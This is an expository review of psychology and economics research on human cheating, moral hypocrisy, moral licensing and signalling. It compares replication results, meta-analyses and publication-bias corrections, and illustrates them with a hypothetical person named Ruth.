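Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants, following a plan published in advance and approved by the original researchers. The main analysis covered the 19 laboratories that met the inclusion criteria. People who could cheat reported solving 0.11 more grids after listing commandments than after listing books (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.31). In the original experiment, they had reported 1.45 fewer. No laboratory found a clear effect in the original direction,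 and results from more religious samples were no different.

This rules out the Ten Commandments effect, at least in this task. It is weaker evidence on whether self-image limits cheating, because people cheated very little. People who had listed books and could cheat reported solving only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, and the confidence interval includes zero. The original gap was 1.16, but Mazar's team had compared claimed scores with scores they had marked themselves. When Verschuere and colleagues did the same, they found a gap of 0.56. They warn that this gap may not come from cheating, because honest people who solved a grid but forgot to circle the numbers would also widen it.

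The theory is hard to refute in its general form. Unless someone measures independently how much cheating people's self-image allows, one can explain any amount of cheating as the amount it allowed.

### When cheating is harder or easier to excuse

The explanations' predictions differ most clearly when researchers change how participants could justify themselves. The table shows what each explanation predicts when nobody can override the coin, and when overriding it is possible but harder to excuse, for example because participants have promised to abide by the result.

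| Explanation | Nobody can override the coin | Overriding is possible but harder to excuse |
|---|---|---|
| People avoid comparing conduct with standard | As many people flip, since they expect to be fair | Fewer losers override, if the promise makes them compare |
| They plan to cheat and want to look good | Few people flip | Little change, as long as nobody else can learn of the loss |
| They hope to win and rationalise a loss | As many people flip | As many people flip, but fewer losers override |
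| The equal-chance rule doesn't bind them | Only the generous flip | A promise creates an obligation, so fewer losers override |
| They protect a good self-image | No clear prediction | Fewer losers override |

Whether people choose to flip distinguishes these theories better than how often they override the result. Most of the theories imply that people who lose the flip will be more honest when they have a weaker excuse for ignoring it. But only people who already plan to cheat have a reason to care, before the coin lands, whether they'll be able to ignore it. By this test, the dictator game supports the planning explanation and Miller's randomiser supports the hope explanation, though the stakes may differ enough to account for both results.

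If the experimenter instead makes the excuse easier, for example by stressing that the flip is optional, people who rationalise a loss should override the result more often, while people who had planned to cheat would override it anyway. Miller's third study only partly tests this, because it measured how justifiable people found it to ignore an optional flip, not how many more of them ignored it.

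## Replications and larger studies of private dishonesty

The 1997 override rate of 80% comes from ten American students who flipped a coin. Since then, researchers have run similar experiments on several hundred people at a time, online and in China, and economists have collected tens of thousands of private coin tosses and dice rolls. People also cheat in these studies, but in most of them much less often than Batson's participants did.

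### The coin flip online

Dong, van Prooijen and van Lange (2019), in *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy*, ran three experiments with 1,151 American online workers. Each worker divided two arithmetic tasks, one taking five minutes and the other 20, with an anonymous partner. In the third experiment both tasks paid the same, so the advantage of the short task was the 15 minutes it saved. Workers could take the short task, take the long one, or flip their own coin and report the result.

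The third experiment was the largest and was preregistered. Of 607 people, 321 took the short task without flipping the coin, 44 took the long one and 242 flipped. Of the flippers, 168 said that the coin had given them the short task. A fair coin would give it to about 121, which implies that about 47 of the losers cheated, an override rate of 39% (95% confidence interval 27% to 50%). The rate in the first experiment, which had 101 flippers, was 37%. Dong and colleagues report 18.3% for that experiment because they divide by all flippers, including the winners, who had no reason to cheat. Both override rates are close to the roughly 43% of losers who cheated in Defever's thesis, and well below 80%.

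Hypocrites were also a small minority here. In the third experiment, about seven people openly took the short task for every one who used a coin flip to hide cheating, compared with roughly two to one in 1997.

Dong and colleagues tested whether feeling morally superior makes people more hypocritical. In their third experiment, they gave people a sham personality test, then told half of them that they had scored higher on morality than about nine in ten earlier participants and the other half that they were about average. 51% of the first group chose the coin or the long task, compared with 43% of the second. The feedback made no detectable difference to what people did once they had chosen the coin.

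People who said that being moral mattered a lot to them were more likely to choose to toss the coin or take the long task, but no more likely to be honest about the toss. This resembles Batson's finding about personal responsibility and has the same weakness, because many of the people who got the short task had won it fairly.

### A draw that nobody can win

The second experiment avoided this problem by replacing the coin with a computerised draw that always assigned the long task. Anyone who used the draw and then started the short task had cheated, so the researchers could count cheaters directly, without a formula. Of the 233 people who used the draw and went on to a task, 205 (88%) cheated.

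With the cheats identified, people who cared more about being moral did turn out to be more honest. Dong and colleagues suspect that these people worried that the computer was recording them, which is a drawback of this method. But the difference from the third experiment may come from the better measurement. If the link between caring about morality and honesty was just as strong among the third experiment's losers, including the winners would have diluted it to a little over half its size. That experiment's estimate is too imprecise to rule out a link of that size.

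Sun, Yang and colleagues also used a rigged draw in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion* (2025). They told 211 Chinese undergraduates to choose "a fair allocation method" for dividing a picture-matching game and a set of maths problems with another student, who was fictitious. The students could assign the tasks directly or press a key for a random draw, and 157 chose the draw, which always gave them the maths problems.

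Before the choice, the researchers showed the students either unpleasant or neutral pictures. Some students then remembered strings such as "f594jn8" while they decided, some did a tiring exercise in naming colours, and a control group remembered easy strings such as "3333333". Among students in a neutral mood, 12 of 25 in the control group overrode the draw, compared with 3 of 28 remembering hard strings and 20 of 27 who had done the tiring exercise. After unpleasant pictures, about four in five overrode it, whichever task they had been given.

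Sun and colleagues explain the low figure for the hard strings by arguing that justifying cheating takes mental effort, which people can't spare while they are busy remembering something. This would fit the idea that losers talk themselves out of the result after they see it. But doing what the screen says also takes the least thought, so busy students might have obeyed any instruction. Each group had 23 to 29 students, and Sun and colleagues call for larger, preregistered replications.

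The table compares these experiments with the 1997 study. Where the researchers couldn't see who had lost, the override rate is calculated as 2s − 1.

| Experiment | People who used the coin or draw | Took the better task | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and fairness sentence, 1997 | 10 | 90% | 80% (estimated) |
| Dong and colleagues, own coin, first experiment | 101 | 68% | 37% (estimated) |
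| Dong and colleagues, own coin, third experiment | 242 | 69% | 39% (estimated) |
| Dong and colleagues, rigged draw | 233 | 88% | 88% (observed) |
| Sun and colleagues, rigged draw, neutral control group | 25 | 48% | 48% (observed) |
| Sun and colleagues, rigged draw, all groups | 157 | 62% | 62% (observed) |

The 88% is hard to reconcile with the 37% and 39%, since the participants came from similar pools and did similar tasks. One difference is that people with a coin had to report a false result to cheat, while people with the computer only had to start the other task. The researchers had also told the computer group beforehand that they would have to start the task themselves, to make sure they noticed the opportunity to cheat. The computerised draw may also have attracted people who didn't take it very seriously, since 72% chose it, while only 40% to 46% chose the coin.

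### Lying in order to look fair

Someone who cheats on a coin flip gets both the better task and the appearance of fairness, so it's hard to tell which one she lied for. *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) separated the two in a dictator game. Only the proposer, who divided the money, knew whether there were 8, 10, 12 or 14 units, and she could understate the amount to the recipient.

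Suppose a proposer has 14 units to divide and wants to keep 10. She can offer 4 and be openly unfair, or she can offer 4 and claim that it is half of a total of 8. She keeps 10 either way, so the only benefit of lying is that she looks fair.

The researchers used a standard questionnaire to sort 147 participants, recruited on a Beijing campus, into "prosocials", who care about equality and other people's outcomes, and "proselfs", who mainly care about their own. Half of the participants knew that recipients would eventually learn the true total. Proselfs lied about the total 85% of the time when the truth would stay hidden and 57% of the time when it would come out. Prosocials lied about 40% of the time in both cases. When the truth would stay hidden, proselfs made fewer openly unfair offers and more offers that falsely appeared fair, but secrecy had no detectable effect on how much people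 gave away. At least some of the lying therefore seems to have been meant to make the offers look fair.

A second experiment, with 445 people online, added an anonymous reviewer who would rank the proposers' offers. Proselfs made the most offers that only appeared fair when the reviewer would see just the reported total, and the fewest when the reviewer would see the true total too. This is good evidence that some people lie to impress an audience, which is how Lönnqvist and colleagues explained the coin flip.

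This explanation is incomplete, though. Proselfs in the first experiment still lied more than half the time when they knew the recipient would find out. Tang and colleagues suggest that these proselfs were partly deceiving themselves, but the experiments weren't designed to test this. In the online experiment, people classed as prosocial, meaning that they care about others, lied to strangers 63% of the time when the truth would stay hidden and 37% of the time when it wouldn't.

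### Counting lies without catching liars

Economists often study only the lie, leaving out the partner and the language of fairness. Participants roll a die or flip a coin in private and report the result, and some results pay more than others. As with Batson's coin, researchers can't identify the liars, but they can compare the group's reports with the results expected by chance.

If 600 people each roll a die once, about 100 should roll a six. If 200 report a six, about 100 of those reports are false, so about a fifth of the 500 people who rolled something else lied to get the top prize. This estimate again assumes that everyone who rolled a six reported it honestly. It also misses anyone who lied without claiming a six, such as by reporting a two as a five.

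*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies of this kind, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. To compare die rolls with coin flips, it put every report on a scale from −1 for the lowest-paying result to +1 for the highest. A group that reports truthfully should average about 0, and a group in which everyone claims the top prize averages 1.

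With a coin, this average equals the override rate. If a share s of people report the winning side, the average is s × 1 + (1 − s) × (−1), which is 2s − 1.

The average across all the studies was 0.234. In a coin study, that would mean about 62% of people claimed to have won and about 23% of losers lied. With a six-sided die, it would mean an average report of about 4.1, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest. The 23% is converted from an average that pools dice and coins, and Abeler and colleagues did not measure it in coin studies alone.

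Abeler and colleagues conclude that people give up about three-quarters of what they could gain by lying. Even in the countries with the most lying, people gave up about half. When people reported many coin tosses in a row, fewer than one in 20 always claimed to have won. In dice studies, more people report the second-highest number than chance would predict, which shows that some people lie by less than they could. They may not want to stray too far from the truth, as self-concept maintenance would predict, or they may think that a six looks suspicious.

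*The truth about lies* (Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, 2019) analysed 565 experiments with 44,050 choices. Besides coin and dice tasks, it included games in which one player can mislead another, and puzzles like the number grids in Mazar's study. Results depended on the task. For example, about the same percentage of people lied about dice as about puzzles, but those who lied about dice lied by considerably more. The two syntheses probably share many of their studies, so they don't independently confirm each other.

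Gerlach and colleagues also found substantial evidence of publication bias in almost all their measures of dishonesty, meaning that some results were more likely to be published than others. Since then, research on dishonesty has also faced fraud allegations and retractions. It is still likely that some people cheat, since many laboratories have found more reported wins than chance predicts, but the exact averages are less reliable than their sample sizes suggest.

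### Why Batson's figure is so much higher

Part of the gap between Batson's 80% and the 23% from Abeler and colleagues could be luck. If the true override rate was 23%, at least nine of ten flippers would take the prize about 6% of the time. But about 85% or more of flippers also took the prize in the Batson group's other coin experiments, except the one with a mirror, and luck is unlikely to explain all of those results.

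The size of the prize doesn't seem to be the reason either. In the studies that Abeler and colleagues combined, the most that participants could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and people lied about as much for large sums as for small ones.

Unlike many die-rolling studies, Batson's experiments had a victim, because somebody had to do the dull task. If anything, one would expect a victim to make people more honest. *Does competitive winning increase subsequent cheating?* (Colman, Pulford and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of how much a victim matters. In this preregistered study, 259 British students rolled two dice under a cup and were to take 25p per spot from an envelope containing £3. Honest students would have taken 175p on average.

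The control group, who heard nothing about a victim, took 203p. The other students had just won or lost a contest and were told that the rest of the money would go to another student. Winners took 213p and losers took 204p. On Abeler and colleagues' scale, these figures are between 0.22 and 0.30, close to the general average. The differences between the groups were not significant, so there's no sign that having a victim made students take less, although the contest makes this an imperfect comparison.

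Colman and colleagues tested a well-known claim that winning a contest makes people cheat more afterwards, and found no support for it. The original researchers had concluded that people who hadn't competed didn't cheat, but only 23 participants in that part of their study could have cheated. Colman and colleagues calculate that a group of that size had about a 6% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed.

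Batson's sentence about fairness may have made a difference, but simple moral reminders seem to do little to make people more honest in private. Huynh, Stratmann and Rilke (2024), in *No influence of simple moral awareness cues on cheating behaviour*, asked 551 online workers to flip a coin 20 times. Each reported head earned the worker a ticket for a $50 lottery, and each reported tail earned one for UNICEF, to feed malnourished children. Some workers first read that their reports had a moral side, or that $50 could feed 100 suffering children. Others were asked to picture those children smiling or watching them flip. Workers in every group reported more heads than expected by chance, and none of the prompts made a significant difference.

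The most likely explanation is that the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Someone who rolls a die has to lie to get more money. One of Batson's participants could assign herself the good task, as the experimenter had said she was free to do, without saying anything false about the coin. She may not have felt that she was lying, because many people think an optional coin flip leaves them free to choose, as Miller's third study found. The contrast between Dong's coin and Dong's computer also fits this explanation. Sun's control group fits it less well, because those students didn't have to lie either and only 48% of them overrode the draw. With 25 students, though, the true figure could be anywhere from about 28% to 69%.

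The studies also selected participants differently. Everyone in a die-rolling study rolls the die, but Batson's flippers chose to flip. The flippers therefore exclude people who would rather just take the prize, and a high proportion of them may want an excuse to take it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Meta-Analysis on the Psychology of Lying* quotes Hertwig as saying that dishonesty "is not simply an individual characteristic" but interacts with people's circumstances. If he's right, there is no single override rate, and predicting what Ruth will do requires knowing how much she would have to lie.

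### Judging oneself and one's own group

Psychologists also use "moral hypocrisy" to mean condemning in others what one excuses in oneself. Valdesolo and DeSteno reported in 2007 that people judged unfairness more leniently when they or members of their own group were responsible. This matters to a learner who relies on what people condemn, because those judgements might depend more on who acted than on what they did.

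Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, repeated the work online with Americans. One experiment, with 610 people, copied the original and used minimal groups, which researchers create on a trivial basis. The other, with 606 people, used Democrats and Republicans. The original findings did not replicate. People in minimal groups still favoured their own group, and Democrats and Republicans were biased against the other party. The researchers describe the evidence for hypocrisy between groups as mixed.

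Some group bias in moral judgement held up, but the specific pattern from 2007 did not. The kind of bias also seems to depend on the groups. Favouring one's own side and being harsh on the other can produce the same gap in how the two are judged, but favouritism would mislead a learner into thinking some wrongs are acceptable, while harshness would make ordinary conduct look worse than the speaker thinks it is.

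In another experiment by Sun and colleagues, 150 students rated how acceptable various wrongs were when either they or somebody else was the culprit. The control group was about half a point more lenient towards themselves. Students who were remembering hard strings showed almost no difference, as in the experiment with the draw, while those who had done the tiring exercise were about a full point more lenient towards themselves. The students judged stories, not their own conduct, so the experiment shows only that people apply a softer standard when they imagine themselves as the culprit.

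### How much of the coin result holds up

It is well established that some people lie about private results when they benefit from it, and that most lie less than they could. It is also fairly clear that some people who choose a fair procedure then cheat on it, since Dong's two coin experiments and Defever's thesis all found this with larger samples than Batson's. The evidence that nearly everyone who loses the toss cheats comes from small groups and from the rigged draw in Dong's second experiment. The evidence for effects of mood and memory also comes from small groups.

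Dong's third experiment, which was large and preregistered, comes close to replicating the original coin-flip experiment but differs from it considerably. The participants were online workers who used their own coins, were trying to save 15 minutes rather than win a raffle ticket, and had just received feedback on how moral they were. Dong and colleagues also don't describe telling them that most people consider a coin flip fair, so the experiment doesn't directly test what people do after hearing that standard.

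If only the flipper could see the coin, a direct replication would need roughly 320 flippers to estimate an override rate of about 40% to within ten percentage points. That is more than any of these coin experiments had. If the researchers could see who lost, about 90 losers would be enough.

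## Moral licensing: worse conduct after good deeds

Psychologists who study moral licensing suspect that people who have just done a good deed behave worse than they otherwise would have. If so, how Ruth treats the coin depends partly on what she did earlier that day, which nobody in the coin experiments asks about. She would probably be less fair after a morning at a food bank than after a morning in bed, though most people would guess the opposite.

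### How the experiments work

Researchers randomly assign some participants to do something good, or to recall or imagine doing it, while a control group does something neutral. Everyone then faces the same temptation. Random assignment should make the two groups equally decent at the start, so any reliable difference in how they handle the temptation comes from the deed.

In Monin and Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001), participants who had a chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements were then more willing than others to favour a man for a stereotypically male job. In another experiment, people who first had the chance to choose a woman or an African American for a neutral job were more likely to later reject a member of the same group for a job stereotypically associated with the majority.

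The good deed in the first of these experiments was disagreeing with a sexist statement, which requires no sacrifice. Participants had therefore only professed a value, and doing so seems to have made them more willing to act against it.

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, asked students to write a short story about themselves using a list of words. Each list had either flattering words such as "caring" and "kind", unflattering words such as "greedy" and "selfish", or neutral words such as "book" and "keys". The students could then pledge money to charity. Those given flattering words pledged one fifth as much as those given unflattering ones.

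That comparison can't establish licensing, because the flattering words may have made students stingier, or the unflattering words may have made them more generous to make up for their faults, which psychologists call moral cleansing. Only the group with neutral words can separate the two explanations. The difference between the flattering and neutral groups was fairly large (d = 0.62), but each group had only 14 to 17 students and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.11 to 1.35, so the original data were compatible with no licensing.

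### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have two ideas about how a good deed could license a bad one. The first, moral credits, is that good deeds build up a balance that people can draw on to offset bad ones. Ruth knows that ignoring the coin is wrong, but feels that her morning at the food bank makes up for it. Rumen Iliev explains the intuition in Live Science's *Saints & Sinners Both Find Moral Balance*, saying that nobody can put all their time and money into doing good, so people have to make trade-offs.

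With moral credentials, a good record changes how the next act looks. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, give the example of a personnel manager who has just objected to some racist statements and then prefers a White applicant to an equally qualified Black one. His objections show him that he isn't racist, so he doesn't see his choice as discrimination that his good record has to offset.

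Moral credits should run out, and it shouldn't matter much whether the bad act resembles the good one, so a morning of volunteering could license a lie. Moral credentials should last as long as the record of good deeds does. But they work only when the bad act could have an innocent explanation and the record is relevant to it, so objecting to racism doesn't make theft look innocent.

Researchers have had little success in telling the two mechanisms apart. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), Rotella, Jung and colleagues compared studies in which the bad act was plainly bad with studies in which it was ambiguous, and found no reliable difference in the amount of licensing. It also didn't matter whether the good and bad acts belonged to the same area of life, such as discrimination or the environment. Both results fit the credits explanation slightly better, but the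 researchers had to judge from written descriptions how ambiguous each act was, and they conclude that they don't know which mechanism is at work.

### A modest average, then failed replications

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg's *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. Published studies had larger effects than unpublished ones. The average study had about 81 participants, which gives a little better than one chance in four of detecting an effect if its true size is 0.31. An 80% chance requires about 330 participants.

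A literature of such small studies should contain many failures, and Blanken's group had already reported three. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), they repeated Sachdeva's experiments with 105 and 150 students in a Dutch laboratory and 940 Americans online. Students in the first study were asked to pledge money. Those in the second imagined managing a factory and said how much of the time they would run costly filters that remove toxic gases. The online participants did both tasks.

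People who wrote about their good traits did not behave worse than people who wrote neutral stories in any of the three replications. Pooling these results with those of the original studies gave an average effect of d = 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35. Online participants who wrote about their bad traits did give more to charity, which is some sign of moral cleansing.

Between 44% and 56% of participants in these replications didn't follow the instructions. One began a story about a kind and caring person named Alyssa, and another wrote that they were neither very caring nor compassionate. The researchers found no licensing even among participants who had written about their own good traits, the only ones who could be expected to feel licensed.

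Monin and Miller's first experiment replicated better. Many Labs 3, in which many research sites repeated the same set of experiments, tested it on 3,134 people and found an effect in the predicted direction, with d = 0.15 compared with 0.87 in the original. The original researchers responded in *Be careful what you wish for* (2016) that their theory had predicted only this overall effect, not the difference between men and women that unexpectedly appeared in the original data and did not replicate. They argue that researchers should decide beforehand which result a replication is meant to test.

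Their second experiment has fared worse. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated it online with 932 Americans. When the choice concerned ethnicity, the effect was close to zero (0.02 to 0.08, depending on which participants they counted). When it concerned gender, the effect reversed (−0.38 to −0.50), and participants who had established their credentials were less inclined to express a preference that might look prejudiced. Chambers (2024) confirms in a published recommendation, *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, that reviewers accepted the plan before anyone had collected any of the data, which makes selective reporting much harder.

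### Correcting for the studies nobody published

An average of published studies is too high if researchers mostly publish the ones that worked. *Moral licensing* (Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, 2017) combined 106 effects and found an average of d = 0.32. Kuper and Bott reanalysed its data, but first had to correct errors. One effect of about 0.5 appeared as 3.2 and 3.5 because the original researchers had confused two measures of spread. The results of Blanken's failed replications were entered with the wrong sign, both in this dataset and in Blanken's own meta-analysis. After these and other corrections, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27.

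They then adjusted for publication bias in two ways. One uses the fact that small studies have large standard errors (SE), and need large effects to reach statistical significance. If small studies with small effects go unpublished, those that remain will show larger effects the less precise they are. Fitting the line

d = a + b × SE

to the studies gives an estimate, a, of what a perfectly precise study would find. That estimate was −0.05, or no licensing. The other method estimates how likely researchers are to publish a result that isn't significant, and works out what the average would be if all such results had appeared. It gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott suspect that the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

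Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch argued that publication bias wasn't a serious problem, because it would take 4,531 unpublished null results to make their average effect non-significant. Kuper and Bott point out that this calculation assumes the unpublished studies average zero. If there is no real effect and researchers publish the studies that favour licensing, the unpublished ones must on average show the opposite effect, and far fewer of them would be enough.

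### When good deeds lead to more good deeds

Earlier meta-analyses also left out many relevant experiments. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues note in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (2024) that these meta-analyses included a study only if its researchers had predicted licensing. This rule excluded most work on the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In one such study, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. This study was designed like a licensing experiment but had the opposite result.

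Ferguson and colleagues analysed 217 effects from 31,242 people. After a good deed, people reliably behaved worse only in studies that measured bad behaviour, such as cheating (g = 0.25). In studies that measured good behaviour, such as giving to charity, the good deed had no reliable effect, except in foot-in-the-door studies, where it made people more helpful (g = −0.44, where a negative value means better conduct). In studies that began with a bad deed, people reliably made up for it only when they could do something good.

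A morning volunteering at the food bank might make Ruth more willing to cheat on the coin flip without making her any less likely to give to charity. Ferguson and colleagues say that current theories can't readily explain this pattern. It would be odd for moral credits to work this way, since they should excuse not giving as well as they excuse cheating.

In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues avoid the problem of unpublished studies by rerunning experiments. They listed about 110 licensing experiments that could be done online, chose among them at random, preregistered each plan, and repeated the experiments with two and a half times as many participants as the originals. Of the 25 findings they could compare, 73% showed licensing in the original studies. In the replications, two showed licensing, one of them only marginally, five showed that a good deed led to better conduct,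 and the other 18 showed no clear effect.

The two findings that at least partly replicated concerned bad conduct, namely misreporting income and immoral acts. The five in which people became more consistent concerned charity and the environment. This pattern fits Ferguson's results, though two studies are too few to rely on. The typical published licensing study was also far too small. Donnelly and colleagues calculate that the median original study had an 11% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in its replication.

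### Whether somebody has to be watching

All of Donnelly's replications took place online, where participants may not care what a researcher they will never meet thinks of them. If licensing depends on having an audience, online studies would miss it. Rotella and colleagues tested this with 155 effects from 115 experiments, involving 21,770 people. Two coders rated each study by whether anybody could see what participants did, in most cases without knowing how large the effect was. For example, someone alone at a computer counted as unobserved, someone filling in a form in a shared classroom as partly observed, and someone answering the experimenter directly as observed.

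In the table, a positive number means people behaved worse after a good deed. The last column shows estimates adjusted for publication bias by averaging 36 statistical models, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Who could see the participants' choices | Effects | People | Average effect (g) | After correction (g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | −0.01 (−0.08 to 0.00) |
| Others were present but not watching, or it was unclear | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | 0.00 (−0.11 to 0.05) |
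| Somebody saw or heard the answers | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 (0.00 to 0.79) |

Rotella and colleagues calculate that the results from observed participants are about nine times more likely if licensing exists than if it doesn't. For unobserved participants, the results are about nine times more likely if licensing doesn't exist, although elsewhere the paper gives this ratio as just under three. The team also found more licensing in face-to-face studies than in online ones, even among unobserved participants, but didn't correct that comparison for publication bias.

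The usual explanation of licensing, that a good deed improves people's opinion of themselves, does not easily account for this pattern. Ruth knows about her morning at the food bank whether or not anybody saw her there, so a private good deed should license her as much as a public one. Rotella and colleagues favour a reputational account, in which only a deed that others know about licenses worse conduct. They suggest that a good reputation is harder to earn than to keep, so someone who has just impressed the experimenter can relax a little, while someone in the control group still has to make a good impression.

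In moral licensing, a good deed may just release people from the extra effort they make in front of a stranger, rather than make them behave worse than they would if left alone. In that case, the control group's behaviour is the unusual one.

Monin and Miller's third experiment is evidence against a reputational explanation. They report that participants who had shown themselves to be unprejudiced were more willing to express a politically incorrect opinion even when the audience didn't know about their credentials. A reputation the audience doesn't know about shouldn't help. But the comparison had only 21 participants by Kuper and Bott's count, and people might feel that they have proved themselves without keeping track of who saw it.

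### Why comparing studies can't settle it

The 115 experiments were not randomly assigned to include an observer. Researchers who used one also chose their own tasks, participants and wording, any of which could have produced the larger effects in their studies. The difference between observed and unobserved studies remained when Rotella and colleagues controlled for whether a study took place online and whether it was published. They couldn't control for differences they didn't measure, including how well each study was run, and they say their results aren't causal.

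The observed studies are also small, with 11 effects from 546 people, or about 50 people per effect. With 50 people in two equal groups, a result is statistically significant only if the effect is about 0.57 or more. If researchers had mostly published significant results, the average would be close to 0.65 even if licensing didn't exist. The correction is meant to adjust for this, but 11 effects provide little data for it. The corrected interval extends down to zero, and the estimate fell to between 0.22 and 0.47 when the team changed the starting assumptions.

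Even if observation causes more licensing, reputation may not be the reason. Being watched also makes people think about themselves, as Batson's group hoped the mirror would. An observer might therefore make Ruth more aware of her good deed and of how good it makes her feel. A lack of observers also cannot explain why Sachdeva's experiment failed to replicate in the Netherlands, because the Dutch team used the original questionnaire in a laboratory and knew of no difference except the country.

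An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning who sees the good deed and who sees how the participant responds to temptation. If licensing depends on reputation, participants should behave worse when the same person sees both, and the effect should disappear when the second observer doesn't know about the good deed. If it depends on self-image, changing the observer should make no difference. Rotella and colleagues know of only one earlier study that manipulated reputation, and it was too small to be informative.

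### What one good act says about a person

Licensing experiments don't imply that we should expect less of someone after seeing them volunteer at a food bank, because in the experiments the researchers decide who does the good deed. Outside the laboratory people decide for themselves, and those who volunteer are probably kinder on average than those who don't.

Suppose half of all people are scrupulous, and 60% of them volunteer, compared with 20% of everyone else. Suppose also that scrupulous people treat a stranger fairly 80% of the time and others do so 40% of the time. Three-quarters of volunteers are then scrupulous, so without licensing, volunteers would be fair 70% of the time and non-volunteers 53% of the time. A licensing effect of 0.15, as in Many Labs 3, would reduce the volunteers' figure to about 65%, still well above that of non-volunteers. An effect of 0.51 would reduce it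 to about 50%, and volunteering would no longer be a good sign. A learner who watches people closely needs to know which effect size is right, because the larger one applies to people who know they are being watched.

Someone trying to learn Ruth's values from her conduct may also be the person she wants to impress. If the reputational account is right, she behaves best when she first meets someone and relaxes once she has made a good impression. An observer who judges her by the first act will overrate her, and one who then sees her behave worse may think her values have changed when they haven't. Seeing her with different people, some of whom already know her, would be a better guide to what she does when nobody is watching than seeing her repeat the same good deed for one observer.

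Some people do good deeds because they are about to do something dubious. *The strategic pursuit of moral credentials* (Merritt, Effron and colleagues, 2012) found that participants who expected to do something that could look racist, such as turning down a Black job candidate, first tried to establish that they were not racist. Someone who sees only the good deed will miss this motive.

Observers tend to judge wrongdoing less harshly when the wrongdoer has a good record. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes how people condemn a hit-and-run driver or an unfaithful spouse less if they know that the person has helped the homeless. This is often reasonable, because a good record is a reason to think that an ambiguous act was innocent. It is less reasonable when the record does nothing to explain the act, as with the hit-and-run, or when the person may have built the record in order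 to be excused.

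## When a statement of values carries information

Ruth can try to win somebody's good opinion by volunteering at a food bank or, with far less effort, by saying that fairness matters to her. Since the 1970s, economists have worked out when an audience can learn something from such acts and statements. They care less about whether Ruth is sincere than about whether a person without her values would gain by saying the same thing.

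### What a signal has to cost

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) considers an employer who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. In his example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2, and education doesn't make anyone more productive. However, y units of education cost the more productive applicants y/2 and the others y, where the cost includes effort as well as money.

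Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will do without education if

1 > 2 − y*,

and the more productive ones will get it if

2 − y*/2 > 1.

Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.5, a less productive applicant who got the education would be left with 0.5, so she does better with the lower wage. A more productive applicant would be left with 1.25, so she does better getting the education. The employer can then tell them apart. Economists call this outcome separating because different types of sender behave differently.

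The signal works because it costs one group more than the other. A high cost alone would not be enough. If education cost everybody the same, both groups would make the same choice. They might all buy it, because the employer assumes the worst of anyone who hasn't. When everyone behaves alike, the outcome is called pooling, and in this case the applicants pay for a signal from which the employer learns nothing.

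A large public donation shows generosity only to the extent that giving is easier for generous people than for others. If giving is mainly easier for rich people than for poor ones, the donation is better evidence of wealth.

Spence wrote about people who look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. In his account, the cost of a signal makes it credible in place of a reputation. A colleague who sees someone every week can compare what that person says with what they do, so the cost of a signal matters most among strangers.

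### When free talk informs

People can say that fairness matters without giving anything up. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) explains why statements that require no sacrifice would not inform the employer in Spence's job-market model. Every applicant wants the highest wage, so every applicant would say whatever brings it. Such statements can convey information only if different types of speaker want different responses from the listener.

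Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed what happens when the two sides' interests partly agree. Suppose Ruth joins a committee that awards grants. She knows how fair she is, t, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the chair considers every level equally likely. The chair wants to give her a level of responsibility equal to t, while Ruth wants t + 0.1. Both want the level she gets to be as close as possible to the one they prefer.

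If the chair believed exact reports, Ruth would add 0.1 to hers, so the chair can't trust an exact report but can trust a rougher one. Suppose Ruth says just "low" if her level is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The chair responds with the average of each group, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If Ruth's level is exactly 0.3, she wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both. If her level is lower, she prefers the response to "low", and if it is higher, she prefers the response to "high", so she has no reason to lie.

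With a bias of b instead of 0.1, the dividing line falls at 0.5 − 2b. At a bias of 0.25 it reaches zero, and nothing Ruth says is informative. If the bias falls below about 0.083, the committee can use three categories instead of two. Crawford and Sobel proved in general that speakers reveal only which band they belong to, and that the listener can learn more as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected mistakes in part of the proof, and the theorem still holds.

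Shared interests make communication possible but don't guarantee it. If the chair ignores whatever Ruth says, Ruth has no reason to choose her words carefully, and then the chair is right to ignore them. This "babbling" outcome exists in every cheap-talk model, even when the two sides want exactly the same thing.

A statement about values can be informative when the speaker and listener have the same interests. A patient who tells her doctor that she would rather have a clear head than less pain gives up nothing by saying so, and the doctor can't check whether it's true. But if she lies, she gets the wrong treatment. Such statements are harder to trust when the speaker wants to be admired, because fair and unfair people want that equally.

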